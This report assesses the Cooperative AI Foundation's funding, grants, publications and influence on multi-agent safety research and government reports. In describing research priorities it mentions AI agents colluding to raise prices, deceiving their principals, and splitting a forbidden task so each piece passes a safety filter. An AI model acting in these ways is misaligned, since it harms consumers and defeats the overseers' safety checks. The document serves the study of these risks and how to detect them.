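# The Cooperative AI Foundation's influence on multi-agent safety research and AI policy

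## What is the Cooperative AI Foundation, and how can its influence be judged?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity, founded in 2021, that funds and organises research on cooperative artificial intelligence (AI). This field studies how to give AI systems the abilities and institutions they need to cooperate with each other and with people.

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose behaviour affects one another. Multi-agent safety is the study of the harms that come from these interactions, including harms from agents that pass every safety test on their own. CAIF has spent several million pounds promoting this work, but other people were already doing it, so CAIF's own contribution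 is hard to isolate.

### The charity and the people behind it

The research agenda is older than the charity. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed and named the field. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, worked at Oxford. They had a first draft in August 2019. Dafoe and five others made the case for the field to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground", published on 4 May 2021. The comment also announced the new charity.

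The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. That funder has changed its name twice. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry lists it as Polaris Ventures in an older copy and as Macroscopic Ventures in the March 2025 version. CAIF still depends on this funder. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) puts Macroscopic's payment for 2024 at $3.0 million, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that payment was practically all of CAIF's £2.37 million income that year. CAIF's 2026 *Chief Executive Officer* job notice listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. CAIF had an average of six employees in 2024.

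The board has had close ties to the large AI laboratories from the start. In 2021, the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees: Dafoe; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly. Amodei resigned in March 2025 and Donnelly in June. Hadfield took over the chair from Dafoe in May 2025. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined that month, and Jesse Clifton joined in June. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined later, and Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, introduced him as an author of both papers that launched the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation currently lists six trustees. Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind, Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's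 main funder.

Lewis Hammond, the research director, and David Norman, the managing director, ran CAIF jointly. In September 2026 the charity named its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, where she had spent two years working on strategy (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). In the advertisement for her post, CAIF wrote that its research priorities, and even its basic understanding of cooperative AI, "may need to evolve" because capable agents had arrived sooner than it expected.

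### The founding agenda

Dafoe and colleagues start from situations in which agents could all do better but cannot easily reach that outcome. They name four things that help, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. Understanding helps a car work out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication lets it warn the drivers behind of debris on the road. Commitment matters when a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic and needs another to make room, which the second will do only if the first can credibly promise to keep moving and not settle in its lane. Institutions are the norms and rules that shape everyone's behaviour at once, from informal conventions to congestion charges.

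Cooperative AI addresses a different problem from alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system act as its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Alignment is vertical because the human has priority over the AI system. Cooperative AI is mainly horizontal. It takes the preferences of several principals as given and studies how agents acting for them can bargain, build trust and keep promises. Even perfect alignment would not solve this problem, since two loyal negotiators can fail to reach a deal that would have suited both their clients.

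They also argued that AI research had focused too much on games such as chess and Go, the source of its famous successes, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither has a reason to cooperate. Most real situations mix common and conflicting interests. Using keywords as a rough proxy, they estimated that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on such games, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. The *Nature* comment made a similar argument. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter as a call for researchers to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action instead of autonomous systems designed for settings without other agents.

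Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that the components of cooperative AI were not new. They traced multi-agent research back to the 1970s and described cooperative AI as a bet that certain conversations between existing fields would be productive. They also warned that cooperative skills can be used for harm, since an agent that understands others well can deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises also allows an agent to make binding threats. CAIF shares this concern and prefers to fund research that advances cooperation faster than it advances deception or coercion.

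### The 2025 report

CAIF's best-known publication, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), shifts the emphasis from abilities to dangers. It sorts the ways a group of agents can go wrong by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to align their actions. In one experiment, the team trained one copy of a language model on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Although each had learned a workable rule, together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The team acknowledges that the set-up was crude, with no real sensors or continuous steering.

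Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include overfishing a shared lake and war. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, and someone else is harmed. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

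They then list seven risk factors, conditions that can produce any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something another does not, and may gain by hiding it.
- Network effects: a small change in who is connected to whom alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and market competition favour undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops.
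- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or use binding commitments to threaten.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or capabilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: interactions open new routes of attack.

The report describes its list as neither exhaustive nor free of overlaps. Its recommendations cover evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Under evaluation, it recommends that developers test agents in groups and check those tests against real deployments. Mitigation includes secure protocols for interaction and ways for agents to reward one another for cooperating. Collaboration means borrowing from fields that already manage many interacting parties, such as financial regulation, and working out who is liable when no single system caused the harm. CAIF hoped to reach officials as well as scientists, and its *New Report* announcement offered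 the work as "a basis for policymakers".

### Two pricing agents

A small example illustrates the case for testing agents together. Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner lets an agent set prices and gives it the same lawful instruction, which is to earn as much as possible over the year without contacting competitors. Every morning each agent picks a high or a low price. The figures below are illustrative daily profits for one station, in euros.

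| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 100 | 20 |
| Own price is low | 120 | 60 |

On any single day the low price earns more, whatever the rival charges. But the stations compete every day. Suppose each agent has learned to respond to a price cut by charging the low price from then on. A cut then earns an extra 20 euros on the first day and loses 40 euros on every later day. If an agent weights each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, keeping the high price is at least as profitable when 100/(1 − δ) ≥ 120 + 60δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. An agent that plans for a whole year easily meets that condition. Both prices therefore stay high without the agents exchanging any messages, and drivers pay more.

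Suppose a tester examines one agent alone, in a simulated market where the other station follows a fixed price list. The agent can't influence its rival's future prices, so it learns to charge the low price and appears competitive. Its instructions are lawful and its message log is empty. To find the harm, the tester has to run both agents together and compare the resulting price with a competitive one, or force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

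Something like this may already have happened with adaptive pricing algorithms, which German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and others that found margins rose by 28% where two such stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. They read this as strong evidence of collusion, but they are inferring behaviour from margins, and the algorithms were far less capable than current agents.

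### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence of influence is activity by CAIF, such as holding a summer school. Citation is stronger, since it shows that other people refer to CAIF's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, lists *Open Problems*, the *Nature* comment and the 2025 report in its bibliography, though a citation can reflect either real influence or mere courtesy. Adoption is stronger still and means that others use the concepts, as a laboratory would if it organised its agent tests around miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The strongest evidence is a decision by a funder, laboratory or government to act differently because of CAIF. Some events fit more than one grade. The 2026 call for proposals described in CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* is both an activity of CAIF's and a decision by its partners, who may have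 had their own reasons.

Every grade depends on what would probably have happened had CAIF not existed. CAIF applies this standard to itself, giving priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that "would have been unlikely without our support". The ideas fairly clearly did not depend on CAIF. DeepMind researchers had drafted the agenda before the charity existed, and Hammond and colleagues credit earlier work on multi-agent failures, including a 2019 catalogue by David Manheim and a 2020 research agenda by Clifton. The effect of CAIF's funding is harder to judge. The first major grant in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* was $500,000 for a laboratory that Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. CAIF's funder gave the same laboratory another $3 million directly, so it might well have gone ahead without CAIF.

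CAIF's influence is hard to judge partly because grants and training take years to show results. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that this is why the first report dealt mostly with activities. The charity is also younger in practice than its founding date suggests. It joined the official register only in December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* record, and the Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows total spending of about £92,000 in that year and £2.35 million in the next. At the end of 2026, most students who won its first doctoral fellowships, launched in late 2024, will still be writing their theses. A thin record of results at that point is therefore weak evidence of failure.

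The other obstacle is that the people who cite CAIF's work often helped to write it. The 2025 report has 44 authors, including seven with posts at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at Meta. Five of CAIF's seven listed advisers are authors, as are two current trustees, Hadfield and Clifton. So are Conitzer and Christian Schroeder de Witt, who received two of CAIF's early grants. A citation from any of these people is little evidence of how far the work has spread. Their employers' names are not evidence of adoption either, since Hammond and colleagues state that authorship does not imply that an author's organisation endorses the report, or even that the author endorses every claim in it.

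Bringing 44 people to a common vocabulary may itself have been useful, and may have led some of them to change their research. Showing that it did would require knowing what they were working on before. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, for example, helped write the 2020 agenda at DeepMind, later became advisers to CAIF and led parts of the 2025 report. If DeepMind now takes multi-agent safety seriously, it may have influenced CAIF at least as much as CAIF influenced it.

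## Has it helped make multi-agent safety a recognised research field?

In December 2023 Hammond, CAIF's research director, gave a short talk at a workshop for AI safety researchers. He argued that advanced multi-agent systems would soon operate in high-stakes settings, that they posed different kinds of risk from single agents, and that too little work was being done on those risks. He was also advertising a new round of CAIF grants, so he had a reason to stress the lack of research. But he assumed that most of his audience, even though they specialised in AI safety, had thought less about these risks than about other ones.

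Two and a half years later, Google DeepMind and several other funders joined CAIF in offering up to $10 million for research on the subject. Multi-agent safety had gained recognition by then, though CAIF still described cooperative AI as "an emerging research field" in its 2026 job notice for a chief executive.

The general study of multi-agent systems is decades older than CAIF. The 2026 call for proposals traces its ideas back to Marvin Minsky in 1986, Bernardo Huberman in 1988, and Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995. Eight of the 13 earlier works it lists predate CAIF. Hammond's narrower complaint was that few people were asking what could go wrong among highly capable agents.

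### Grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed 12 grants made since 2021, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) added five more by July 2025. These 17 grants total about $3.7 million. The later list also mentions four other grants from 2025 but gives no details. Most of the money went out in 2023 and 2024. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows £1.80 million in grants to institutions in the first of those years and £750,100 in the second.

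A lack of money does not seem to have held back the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). In 2024 it received just over 350 applications, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked two other applicants to revise their proposals. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserve, against a target minimum of about £150,000. Either few applicants had strong projects in this area, or CAIF had not made clear what it wanted. To address both possibilities, CAIF made changes for 2025. It described its scope more precisely, asked only the best applicants for a full proposal, and opened a separate track for early-career researchers.

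The projects range from psychology to game theory. These are some of the larger ones, along with two small grants on hostile behaviour:

| Recipient | Grant | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | Model how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Measure how language models negotiate, deceive and reason morally in conversation |
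| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Develop standard measures of how cooperative an agent is, based on outcomes |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | Study how self-interested agents come to share norms, for example over a common resource |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Align an AI system with a group whose members disagree |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | Test whether examples of behaviour such as spite in training data make a model likelier to acquire that goal |
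| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | Measure AI systems' ability to coerce |

Procaccia's project is an example of the theoretical work. Suppose two people must share one AI system, which can follow policy A or policy B. The first person values A at 10 and B at 4; the second values A at 1 and B at 4. Adding the scores favours A, by 11 to 8. But the second person's scale is arbitrary. If she had scored everything ten times higher, B would win by 44 to 20, although nobody's preferences had changed. One of Procaccia's two approaches, known as Nash welfare, multiplies the scores instead. B then wins on both scales, by 16 to 10 on the original and 160 to 100 on the new one, because rescaling one person's scores multiplies every product by the same amount. The other approach has each person rank the possible actions and treats the rankings as votes. The remaining task is to find out whether a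 computer can carry out either method efficiently and whether people find the resulting behaviour acceptable.

Akbir Khan at University College London received a grant of only £10,000 for work on opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats other agents as a fixed part of its environment. An agent that shapes its opponents takes into account that they are learning too, and chooses actions that influence what they learn. In the earlier example of the two petrol stations, suppose one station's agent always copies the price its rival charged the day before. The rival earns 100 euros a day if it keeps its price high, soon earns only 60 if it keeps its price low, and averages 70 if it alternates. By trying out these patterns, it learns to keep its price high. Khan's project tested existing shaping methods against new kinds of learner and extended them to more complex games.

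Some grants helped researchers as much as particular projects. A £166,370 grant to Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford paid for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. CAIF says the money let the laboratory "scale faster", which suggests that it would have grown anyway. In Bonn, Wolfram Barfuss received €172,000 to study when learning agents start cooperating without their designer intending it. The resulting paper, "Collective Cooperative Intelligence", appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which is read well beyond AI.

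### Students and contests

CAIF's first doctoral fellowship drew 150 applications, 30% of which it judged both relevant and good. It chose 16 fellows and gave eight of them full funding and the rest smaller benefits. The third round, open until 20 December 2026, is much less generous. According to CAIF's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing, and small equipment grants, but the fellowship will not cover tuition fees or living costs. This can improve the work of students who already have a place and an income, but it is unlikely to bring in people who could not otherwise afford a doctorate.

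The four-day 2024 summer school had 46 participants, mostly people who had just started a doctorate or hoped to start one soon. In CAIF's survey, 74% said it had increased their motivation to work in cooperative AI. After a retreat for 38 senior researchers, a majority reported that it had led to new projects or collaborations. CAIF collected these answers from people who had chosen to attend its events, so they are weak evidence of what participants did afterwards.

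More people took part in the Concordia Contest, which CAIF ran as part of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants built language-model agents that had to cooperate in text-based worlds. As in a tabletop role-playing game, the agents say in ordinary words what they want to do, and a language model narrates what happens. Tilli reported 878 submissions from 197 participants. Only 15 outperformed the best of the baseline agents provided for comparison. CAIF's main aim was to build a community of researchers, and its secondary aim was to produce better agents.

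A year earlier, CAIF had paid $134,175 for a similar contest, also at NeurIPS, run by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. The submitted agents learned by trial and error in a set of simulated games called Melting Pot, and the organisers tested how well they cooperated with partners they had never met. DeepMind researchers had already built the software for both contests, and CAIF brought people to it.

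CAIF has also paid for places on two other organisations' training programmes, as its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes. It gave $34,147 for two scholars at MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has over its surroundings, and Zora Che studied how accurately models judge their own knowledge and that of other models. The other programme, PIBBSS, is a fellowship that applies ideas from biology and the social sciences to AI risk. Its fellow Aron Vallinder studied whether populations of language-model agents develop lasting norms of cooperation as they play economic games. These newcomers entered the field through a small circle of people already connected to CAIF. Song and Che worked under Kleiman-Weiner, a CAIF grantee, and Vallinder under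 Edward Hughes, a CAIF adviser.

### The $10 million call

The clearest sign of wider acceptance came on 11 June 2026, when CAIF opened a call for research proposals with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government funder). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported it. The call offers up to $10 million, more than four times CAIF's total spending in 2024. Neither CAIF's announcement nor DeepMind's shows how much each funder is contributing.

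Schmidt Sciences runs the process. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious one. Both kinds of project would last one to two years. Companies could take part but not lead. The rules excluded lobbying and research meant to promote a particular law or policy. Applicants also had to show why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they proposed to work on.

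The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names three papers as the inspiration for the call. DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers whether human-level AI will first appear as a network of specialised systems, none of which reaches that level alone. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" argues that agents need a secure way to make contracts with each other without an intermediary. The third is CAIF's 2025 report, cited for its claim that interacting agents fail in ways single agents do not. The 13 older works include at least five by people with ties to CAIF, among them its current chair and her predecessor.

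The detailed agenda, which appears in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four parts:

- Testbeds: realistic simulations in which many advanced agents can interact for long periods with tools, memory and limited budgets. The funders consider this the main bottleneck, since much existing work relies on simplified games.
- The science of agent networks: how the traits of individual agents add up to the behaviour of a group. One concern is that agents could divide a forbidden task into pieces so harmless that each passes its own safety filter.
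- Infrastructure: ways to establish an agent's identity, track its reputation and make its promises believable. An agent might, for instance, hand a decision to a simpler program whose code the other side can read.
- Oversight: methods to detect secret coordination, trace a failure to the agents responsible, and slow or halt a group that is becoming unstable.

Much of the agenda corresponds to the risk factors in the 2025 report, including network effects, emergent agency, commitment and security. Collusion has its own research topic, but the funders organised the agenda by the kinds of research needed rather than by the report's categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion. CAIF was one of the funders, so it is unsurprising that the agenda also cites 2026 work by Cecilia Elena Tilli, CAIF's associate director, on how the traits of individual agents affect a whole system.

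DeepMind gave CAIF less credit when it wrote on its own behalf. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says "our 2025 research" established a framework for understanding interactions between agents, and points to DeepMind's later work on traps that hostile websites and users can set for agents. It names CAIF as a partner but does not mention the 2025 report by title. It also calls multi-agent safety "a new area of research", although it cites work from 1986.

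The partners' decision to spend money is stronger evidence than a citation, but it does not show that CAIF persuaded them, because DeepMind has long been involved in the field and two of its employees sit on CAIF's board. No other large AI developer joined the call. The funders planned to name the winners in autumn 2026, but CAIF's blog had announced none by 26 October. The effect on research will depend on the winning projects, which will run into 2027 or 2028.

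### Would the field have grown anyway?

Multi-agent safety would probably have become a recognised research field without CAIF, though perhaps later and in a different form. The timing suggests that the spread of agents mattered more than CAIF's advocacy. Rohin Shah, who directs DeepMind's work on the safety of human-level AI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that a new class of risk had arisen because agents were reaching the mass market. These agents can act without human oversight and take instructions from other agents. Google had made such products the centrepiece of its developer conference the month before. DeepMind's researchers had made the case for cooperative AI in 2020, but the joint fund came only once agents were on sale.

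Other funders were also starting to support multi-agent research. In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* presented early results from a separate pilot programme on how agents communicate and coordinate. One of its projects built GlossoGen, a platform for observing how communication develops in a population of agents. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed a University of Toronto project on whether sanctions can regulate groups of language-model agents. ARIA had its own programme on trust between agents. Some of these organisations would still have paid for multi-agent research without CAIF.

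Commercial demand, however, would not have covered every part of the field equally. A company that sells teams of agents loses customers if the agents get in each other's way, so it has good reason to fix miscoordination. But customers can profit from collusion. Both petrol stations in the earlier example make more money when their agents keep prices high, and neither owner would pay to have that discovered. More generally, according to the joint call, market forces will solve some problems and leave others.

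CAIF's priorities fit that gap. It tells fellowship applicants that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, and it is much less likely to fund work on agents that share a goal. The joint call likewise concentrates on agents that belong to different principals. CAIF may well have pushed the call in that direction, although ARIA's interest in contracts between agents would also favour that focus. CAIF is more likely to have influenced which questions the funders asked than to have given them the idea of funding the field.

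### Objections to the agenda

The founders of the field warned that cooperative skills can be used to cause harm, and that warning applies to CAIF's own grants. The agent that taught its rival to keep prices high was good at cooperating, and drivers paid more as a result. Opponent shaping would help a cartel in the same way.

CAIF replies that it wants people to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", which includes being able to prevent cooperation. It asks fellowship applicants whether their research could contribute to more dangerous systems and how they would reduce that risk. Hatz addresses the problem directly in her project, where she aims to measure AI systems' coercive abilities and model the harm they could do. These efforts answer only part of the objection, because a test for coercive ability is as useful to a developer who wants to increase it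 as to one who wants to remove it. How CAIF chooses and publishes research therefore matters as much as its stated aims.

Other critics might accept all this and still say that aligning single systems should come first. If developers cannot make one agent do what its principal wants, there seems little point in designing institutions for thousands of them, because an agent that deceives its own principal will not respect a contract with someone else's agent. CAIF leaves single-agent alignment to others, and its fellowship rules generally exclude research on aligning one agent with one person.

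The objection is strongest for the systems in use today. The joint call acknowledges that most current multi-agent systems are teams under a single principal, and for these, aligning each agent better would remove many of the dangers. Better alignment would help less once agents from rival companies start dealing with each other, because it does not settle conflicts between principals.

CAIF and its partners also argue against waiting for alignment research to finish. Companies are already adopting protocols that let agents exchange messages and tasks, such as A2A, and these tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security. A protocol becomes more valuable as more companies adopt it, so a widely used one is hard to replace. If alignment research takes another decade, the rules for how agents interact will have settled long before then. The call is therefore for work that tests and strengthens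 existing protocols instead of creating competing ones.

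## Have international and government reports taken up its work?

Two international reports from 2026 cite CAIF's 2025 report, and one of them adopts its distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Both advise governments but are not binding. An Australian government report and a large survey of experts also cover multi-agent risks, but their links to CAIF are weaker.

### What two international reports took from CAIF

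The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a summary of research on general-purpose AI, which they requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. The first edition came out in January 2025, a month before CAIF's report, so it could not draw on the published text. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) briefly discuss multi-agent systems in the section on reliability.

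They explain how one agent's error can spread to others. For example, a lead agent asked to review research literature might divide the question among several others that search in parallel, and a mistake by any of them can end up in the finished review. They cite Hammond and colleagues both for this point and for the observation that agents may have shared or separate goals, each time alongside five other sources. For the observation about goals, these include the *Nature* comment that launched CAIF.

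The 2025 report is their only source for the statement that some researchers worry about collusion and correlated failures. Failures are correlated when many agents go wrong together, perhaps because they all run on the same model. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving. If the chances are independent, one agent misbehaves on average, and all 100 practically never do. If a single trigger affects every agent alike, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 misbehave together.

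The passage does little more than cite the foundation's work. It mentions coordination failures, conflict and collusion, but never together as a classification, and these ordinary terms could have come from anywhere. It cites other work on the practical questions, such as how to monitor agents' dealings with each other and who is liable when nobody can tell which agent failed. It also states that empirical evidence of collusion and correlated failures "remains limited".

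The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes more use of CAIF's ideas. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In the main report, which sets priorities for safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that agents need to avoid "multi-agent risks such as miscoordination, conflict, or undesirable collusion". They cite Hammond and colleagues, but adopt the three categories as their own description of the problem. They also cite the two papers that founded cooperative AI when they argue that agents need cooperative skills.

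The 2025 report is also one of their main sources on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may still be dangerous among other self-driving cars, which behave differently from people. The writers recommend looking for such failures with a mix of theory, simulation, attacks and field tests. In a summary for people who fund research and develop standards, they list multi-agent red-teaming as one of the priorities for AI agents in the economy.

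A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Its writers cite the 2025 report under three of them:

- Validated deployment: commercial secrecy makes it hard for companies to test their agents against each other.
- Adversarial resilience: traditional tests assume that the attacker is a human, when it may be another agent.
- Multi-agent stability: interacting agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion, so developers need secure protocols and ways to detect failures that compound.

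Secrecy would also make it harder to test the two petrol stations' pricing agents together, since neither owner wants to give its agent to a rival or explain how it works.

### How much would be there without CAIF?

The principle of multi-agent stability might look like CAIF's greatest success with officials, since it gives the charity's subject a place among ten recommended practices. But its writers cite about 15 documents in support of it, and several governments had reached similar conclusions. The main contributions include:

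| Source | Contribution to the principle |
|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | Treats multi-agent threats as a separate kind of security risk |
| Cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Warn of emergent behaviour and cascading failures |
| IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator | Warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable results |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Lists false outputs that spread between agents, deadlock and overload |
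| OWASP, a software security group | Recommends limits on how far one fault can spread |
| Microsoft | Tests large networks of agents for attacks that pass from one to the next |
| CAIF | Distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion |

Most of these bodies worry about cascades, in which one agent's fault brings down others. The companion report's definition of multi-agent stability has the same emphasis. It includes coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades, but not collusion. CAIF contributed a way to classify the failures, but the principle would very probably have existed without it.

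The emphasis on cascades shapes the companion report's advice, which is that organisations should test how the agents in their own systems interact, and share the testing when several systems use the same models, tools or infrastructure. The second part of that advice would cover two petrol stations that bought the same pricing software. Neither part would clearly cover stations that bought from different suppliers, although drivers would pay just as much.

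Counting only the 2025 report understates the contribution of people close to CAIF. The sources for the principle also include the joint call for proposals, DeepMind's work on traps for agents, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, led by Christian Schroeder de Witt, a CAIF grantee and co-author of the 2025 report. But he and the DeepMind researchers might have done this work without CAIF.

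Australia's government went beyond citing research and paid for a report on the subject. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, set out a framework that they developed at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CAIF classifies failures by agents' goals. The Australian framework classifies deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

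- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs several agents to process claims. It can change or stop any of them.
- Federated governance: several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules. Each controls only its own, and their incentives may clash.
- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

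For each risk, the framework identifies who can act. Further down the list, an organisation can do less alone and must rely more on shared rules and public infrastructure. Policymakers can use the framework to find risks that no existing body can address.

CAIF's influence here is at best indirect. Reid and colleagues rely on the *International AI Safety Report*, which in turn cites CAIF, when they argue that agent interactions are a safety concern. The department commissioned their work as a follow-up to an earlier Gradient Institute report on systems controlled by a single organisation. The institute summed up that earlier report's message in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* by saying that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. CAIF makes the same argument, but the institute was already doing its own research on it.

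Commissioning the report was a small government decision. The department states that publishing it does not commit Australia to any course of action, and the writers make no policy recommendations. They say agents are only beginning to interact across organisations, so much of their advice is about the future.

### Where experts rank multi-agent risks

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts about 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, one of which is multi-agent risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated all 24 categories in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's answers and then revise their own.

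Multi-agent risks were not among the five categories the experts rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts also estimated each category's chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that developers and governments take pragmatic precautions, they put all 24 categories above 5% and five above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the estimate for them must be between 5% and 10%.

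That is a high figure for a catastrophe within five years, but every category passed 5%, so it hardly distinguishes multi-agent risks from the others. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the numbers are average opinions, not measured frequencies.

The ranking may understate the importance of interactions between agents, because the repository assigns each risk to a single category even where categories overlap. "Multi-agent" describes how a harm comes about, while many of the other categories describe the harm itself. If a group of agents colluded to attack a power grid, for example, an expert could reasonably count the harm under cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities, both of which are in the top five. Experts could therefore rank the multi-agent category low without thinking that interactions between agents are safe. Still, the ranking suggests that most experts worry more about other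 risks, although CAIF's subject is now a standard entry in lists of AI risks.

### People who worked on both sides

Two of the 2025 report's authors had formal roles in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh was in the writing group, and Vincent Conitzer was a senior adviser. Four more (Hammond, Alan Chan, Adam Gleave and Chandler Smith) reviewed it informally, as did Dafoe, a CAIF trustee. Chan and Gleave also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Smith and The Anh Han co-wrote the expert survey with many others.

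Nobody can rule out from the published record that CAIF's circle was citing itself, because the contributor lists do not show who wrote the relevant passages or suggested the citations. But these people were a small minority in each project, and government nominees, companies and civil society groups also reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers did not need CAIF to tell them about multi-agent systems, since another of their senior advisers was Nick Jennings. The joint call cites his 1995 work with Michael Wooldridge as a forerunner.

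The reservation about limited evidence also suggests that the passage is somewhat independent of CAIF. If CAIF's allies had controlled it, they would have had little reason to cite their report for a concern and then immediately qualify that concern.

The citing documents are also not independent of each other. Bengio helped lead both international reports, and the Singapore writers drew many of their research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report*. Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray and Kwan Yee Ng worked on both reports and on the expert survey. The Australians also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*. The four documents therefore represent fewer than four separate judgments that multi-agent risks matter.

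CAIF has since worked with more contributors to the two reports. Its *New Memo*, from September 2026, thanks Patricia Paskov, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Elham Tabassi, who contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Two other contributors to the Consensus, Sebastian Hallensleben and Sam Boger, spoke at the seminar advertised in CAIF's *When AI Agents Meet*. The memo and seminar came after both reports, so they are better evidence that this community is small than that CAIF influenced the drafting.

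### Is the evidence still limited?

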